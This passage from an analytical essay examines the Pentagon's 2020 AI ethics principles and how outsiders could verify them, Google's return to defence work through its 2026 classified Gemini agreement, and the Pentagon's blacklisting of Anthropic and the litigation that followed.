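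The removal of "outcomes" may matter more. When the board published its proposal, Michael McQuade, one of its members, told reporters that nobody could excuse a failure by saying "the machine screwed up". The adopted text makes personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but no longer expressly for the results. The edit weakened the principle that came closest to answering Kosmyna, though it did not free commanders from liability, because the law of war still applies to the people who use a weapon.

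### What an outside engineer could check

Marcuse's word "verifiable" suggests testing each principle by asking whether an engineer outside the department could find out if the department was keeping its promise, and what would happen if it was not.

The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document describes layers of responsibility, starting with the officials who design, buy and test a system and continuing with the commanders who use it. An engineer at a supplier might know the contracting official but would rarely learn who approved a particular use. Military justice can apply if someone breaks the law of war, as it could before 2020, but the responsibility principle adds no new penalty. The board also noted that the government protects some suppliers from claims by third parties, which could encourage them to take more risks.

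To check for bias, an engineer would need the training data and the system's error rates for different groups of people. A contractor may have these during development, but not necessarily once the military adds its own data. The board suggested a way for personnel to dispute an AI system's unfair evaluation of them, for example in a promotion decision. It proposed nothing similar for civilians whom software had mistaken for fighters. It thought the principle might apply more to non-combat systems. In combat, it wanted systems "appropriately biased" towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

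Traceability looks more promising. The board recommended recording where data came from, who had used a system and for what purpose, partly to prevent uses its makers had not intended, which Google's employees had feared. But under the department's version only "relevant personnel" must understand the system, and neither that version nor the board's entitles a supplier's engineers to see the logs after delivery. If records were missing, only the department would be likely to notice the breach.

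Engineers can test reliability themselves if the department gives them the defined use and realistic data. But the principle sets no pass mark. Officials could test software as unreliable as Maven's early version, read the results, field it anyway, and still satisfy a requirement for testing. The board recommended that the department develop benchmarks, but admitted that existing methods were inadequate for some systems that keep learning, and that fully testing several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible".

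Engineers could build and test the off switch before delivery, but they could not confirm that it remained in the version sent to the field or that an operator would have time to use it. Eric Schmidt, the board's chair, said the military must not cross a line that would breach "this notion of a human in the loop", Federal News Network reported. Yet the board acknowledges in its supporting document that humans cannot be in the loop all the time. It advises the department not to use a system that may lead to unintended harm, but the department would judge for itself whether a system poses that risk.

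The principles therefore gave engineers sensible questions to ask but little power to insist on answers. The board wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the military's AI work, to assess whether the department was applying the principles properly. This internal check would fall short of a verifiable commitment to outsiders.

### The dispute over the purpose of the exercise

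Suchman, who had taken part in the consultation, told the Associated Press that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", as quoted in The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war*. She presumably meant that the department was using the language of ethics to win approval without changing its conduct.

There is good evidence that winning approval was one of the aims. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) reported during the review that the guidelines might "woo Silicon Valley to defense work". Klare wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) that the department's leaders had feared more resistance like Google's. When the department adopted the principles, a report by the news agency AFP in SpaceWar, *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use*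 (2020), described them as a measure "aimed at convincing US tech giants to collaborate".

Marcuse had been open about his aim of winning engineers over by offering them something real, and it does not by itself discredit the principles. The board's conclusion that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities" is a more serious problem for his case. The board regarded them as consistent with existing policy and law, and it left open when, if ever, an algorithm may decide to kill a person. An engineer who took Marcuse's talk of constraints at face value could reasonably have expected the principles to name at least one use of AI that the Pentagon would give up, but they do not.

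Defenders of the principles instead expected them to work through the routine testing and buying of software. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, said his teams would use the principles to guide "the testing, fielding and scaling" of AI. Shanahan promised procurement guidance, technical safeguards and training. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had hired an ethicist to help put the principles into practice.

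This is a fair reply to the charge that the principles were only words, if the guidance is specific. A contract that requires documented data, a stated error rate and a working off switch would give a supplier's engineers firm grounds to object when someone wanted to skip a step. It could also let the department reject a poor product. But the department would still decide what to require and when to waive it, and in February 2020 Shanahan's teams had not yet written the procurement guidance.

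## How far cooperation returned after 2020

Marcuse left the Pentagon for Google in April 2020, two months after the department adopted its AI principles. Google was already looking for defence work again. In 2025 it dropped the rule against weapons that it had written after the Maven protest, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Meanwhile, the Pentagon stopped accepting suppliers' limits on how it uses AI, and it cut off Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for insisting on two such limits.

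### Marcuse at Google

Google made Marcuse head of strategy and innovation for its global public sector business. According to Defense One, the job involved the company's sales to the Pentagon, other national security agencies, state and local governments, and other countries. The Maven protest had helped persuade Google to drop out of the competition for the JEDI cloud contract. But in November 2019 Kent Walker, the executive who had announced the handover of Maven, said the company was eager for more defence contracts that fitted its published principles. Marcuse would lead some of that work.

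Marcuse told Defense One that in his last job he had cared about "building the bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley". He thought the relationship helped citizens get the government they deserve and protected democratic values. He said that over the previous two years he had seen "a healthy embrace of the tech sector" at the Pentagon.

These were much the same views he had held in government, but he now worked for a company that stood to gain if the Pentagon acted on them. The move is a reason to treat his later statements as those of someone whose employer sells to the department, but it does not discredit what he said in 2018, more than a year earlier. His other interests in the field include adviser or board roles at several defence start-ups and investment firms, according to CSIS, a research organisation in Washington.

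In 2022 Marcuse came close to discussing Maven in public. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Defense Innovation for the Twenty-First Century*, the moderator, Colonel Myles Caggins, described the project and the protest and asked when machines were "doing too much". He said he would hear from Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the council, and then from Marcuse, but after Kahn answered he asked Marcuse about TikTok instead. When an audience member later asked about the ethics of using AI in strategic decisions, again only Kahn replied. Marcuse therefore gave no view on Maven, but the transcript does not suggest that he was avoiding the subject.

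He spoke at more length about the defence budget. He cared more about how the Pentagon decides what to buy than about what it buys, and he said the United States was in "a bureaucratic dogfight against China" with a seven-year delay between moving the throttle and seeing the plane respond. He had already complained about slow adoption in 2018. He also said he had told Google during his job interviews that he intended to return to public service.

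There appears to be no public record of Marcuse discussing military AI in 2025 or 2026. Google Cloud listed him as a speaker in 2026 alongside the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, giving his title as director of strategic initiatives for defence. The Council on Foreign Relations' undated biography, *Joshua Marcuse*, also names him as the lead for responsible AI at Google's public sector company. He would be well placed to explain how Google's limits apply to military customers, but there is no evidence that he took part in the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, or of what he thought of it.

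### Google's return to defence work

Google announced a separate subsidiary, Google Public Sector, in the week of the 2022 event. Marcuse told the audience that the requirements of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were a prominent reason for creating it. That December the Pentagon divided JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

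Google's pledge on weapons was still in place at that point, but it covered technologies whose principal purpose was to cause injury, so general cloud computing did not obviously conflict with it. Fortune (2026) reported that Google removed the pledge in February 2025, along with its promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms. Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who lobbied against the Pentagon deal, says that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to reconcile with the changes to the written rules.

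On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was available at launch. A newspaper column, *Guess who the US military just recruited* (2026), contrasted the launch with the employees' letter of 2018. Google Cloud described Gemini as the first enterprise AI on the platform, available to three million civilian and military personnel for unclassified work. The cooperation was far larger in scale than Maven, though much of it was office work that few of the engineers surveyed earlier would have objected to.

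The agreement of late April 2026 was more sensitive. It allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini in classified settings for "all lawful use", a source confirmed to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Turner wrote at the time that Google had accepted that it could not veto how the Pentagon used the model.

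A Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract apparently contains language to this effect, but legal experts cited in EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate* considered its "not intended for" wording non-binding, which would mean Google cannot enforce it. Axios described the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, while Built In found the language similar. Google has not commented on the details.

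Days later the Pentagon announced deals for classified work with eight companies. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The department said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology.

Before Google signed the contract, more than 600 of its staff signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to reject it. They argued that people so close to the technology have a direct responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses. Walker defended the deal in a memo to staff, saying that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*). In June a Google director resigned over the contracts (Collins, *‘Google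 Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026), but the company kept the agreement.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had also wanted military work. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and loosened its terms for national security customers. It kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

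Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave them 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the next steps from a court opinion:

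- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

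The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic loses more than its own contract.

The department argued partly that the government, rather than its vendors, should decide how the military uses AI. The Department of the Air Force (2026) made this point in its own strategy that April, promising to favour vendors that allow any lawful purpose so that US law, "not arbitrary private-sector policy", governs its use of AI. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. The department also worried about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the appeal, accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government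 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Amodei was concerned that the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. The offer of lawful use did not settle this because, as Marcuse had conceded in 2018, some of what worried engineers was legal. Anthropic's prohibitions mattered where the law permitted uses the company would not support.

In court, Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, beyond the department's authority and unconstitutional. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk. But a company that supplies and updates a model has some power to change how it behaves, and a commander who relies on the model has reason to worry about that. Still, a published contract term poses a different danger from a hidden change to the software, and Anthropic had been open about its terms.

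In March, more than 900 employees at Google and over 100 at OpenAI signed a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic, EMARKETER reported. Turner adds that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. OpenAI nevertheless made its own agreement with the Pentagon in March, though after a public backlash it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems. Google made an agreement in April.

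The department had relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The second ruling did not overturn the first because they concern different legal powers.

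On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

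### Whether the Pentagon AI principles still apply

The Pentagon does not appear to have rescinded the five principles it adopted in 2020, but its leaders no longer present them as the basis of their AI policy. Hegseth's January strategy memo does not mention them. He redefined responsible AI as using models without ideological tuning or suppliers' restrictions, under a heading that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance, which could include the principles, into line with the memo.

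Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical AI but also does not explicitly withdraw the preference for human control over weapons. It warned that commanders might interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The Air Force's April strategy has three guiding principles, which concern suppliers, speed and data. An undated Department of the Air Force web page lists the Pentagon's 2021 memo on putting responsible AI into practice, but this is weak evidence that anyone applies the memo.

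President Trump's directive of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention the five principles either, but parts of it address similar subjects.

| Pentagon principle | Closest provision in the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. |
| Equitable | Agencies may not use AI to "embed ideological bias". The board's concern had been unintended bias that harms people. |
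| Traceable | No direct equivalent, although agencies must test and verify systems. |
| Reliable | Systems must be reliable and robust, including outside their intended conditions. |
| Governable | Systems must be controllable, so that it is possible to monitor them and take corrective action. |

The wording on robustness is in one respect stronger than the 2020 principle, since the department's lawyers had removed that word from the principle. It also addresses the worry Amanda Askell raised at the Stanford session about systems that encounter unfamiliar conditions.

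The memorandum gives outsiders no new way to check any of this and, by its own terms, creates no right enforceable against the government. Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that found the Pentagon misusing its product could therefore complain, but could not switch it off without that approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

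The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* found "several restraints and guardrails" in the June directives. Both readings have some support, because the memorandum sets stricter demands for the technology while giving suppliers less control over its use.

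Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update. The directive's wording could matter more for autonomous weapons than the status of the principles.

### Why cooperation returned

Stated principles probably helped in the first years. Defense One argued in 2020 that Google's rules had made defence work possible again by making another revolt less likely, and Walker used them to describe which contracts the company wanted. There is less evidence that the Pentagon's principles helped, since over half of the AI professionals in the CSET survey said those principles made no difference. Neither set can explain the agreements of 2026, because by then Google had deleted its weapons pledge and the Pentagon had stopped mentioning ethics in its strategy.

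Money gave companies a lasting reason to return. EMARKETER put the potential federal revenue at billions of dollars, and Google had built a subsidiary to pursue government customers. But the JEDI contract had been worth up to $10 billion, and Google still left both Maven and the JEDI competition. Money therefore better explains why executives wanted the work than why they became willing to pursue it over their staff's objections.

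Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have changed some minds. Kahn, who had surveyed machine-learning researchers, said at the 2022 event that most were more open to working with the Defense Department than with the police, especially given the example of Ukraine. But she was comparing two customers, and gave no figures for attitudes before and after the invasion. The surveys by Zhang and colleagues, CSET and RAND date from 2019 to 2021, too early to show any effect. Google created Google Public Sector a few months after the invasion, but Marcuse attributed this to the government's requirements.

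Both sides prominently cite rivalry with China to justify cooperation. Hegseth called military AI a race, and the Pentagon said the eight companies shared its belief that American leadership in AI is indispensable. But Work and Marcuse had made the same case in June 2018, while Google was leaving Maven. The argument may have become more persuasive as Chinese AI improved, but executives also have an interest in giving a patriotic reason for a profitable contract.

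Employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018, and Fortune (2026) argued that their power had waned since Maven. The letter against the classified agreement had about 600 signatures, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018, and opposition from DeepMind researchers did not stop the agreement. Google had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some staff may have kept quiet as a result, but the smaller number of signatures does not prove it, and hundreds still signed.

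The Pentagon had also changed. When Google left Maven, officials complained but still hoped to win the company back. In 2026 a company that held to its limits risked being excluded from defence work, including work for other contractors. OpenAI and Google signed soon after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk. They may have feared the same treatment, seen a chance to take a rival's place, or already been close to agreement. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, but the companies were now negotiating with a customer that had punished a refusal.
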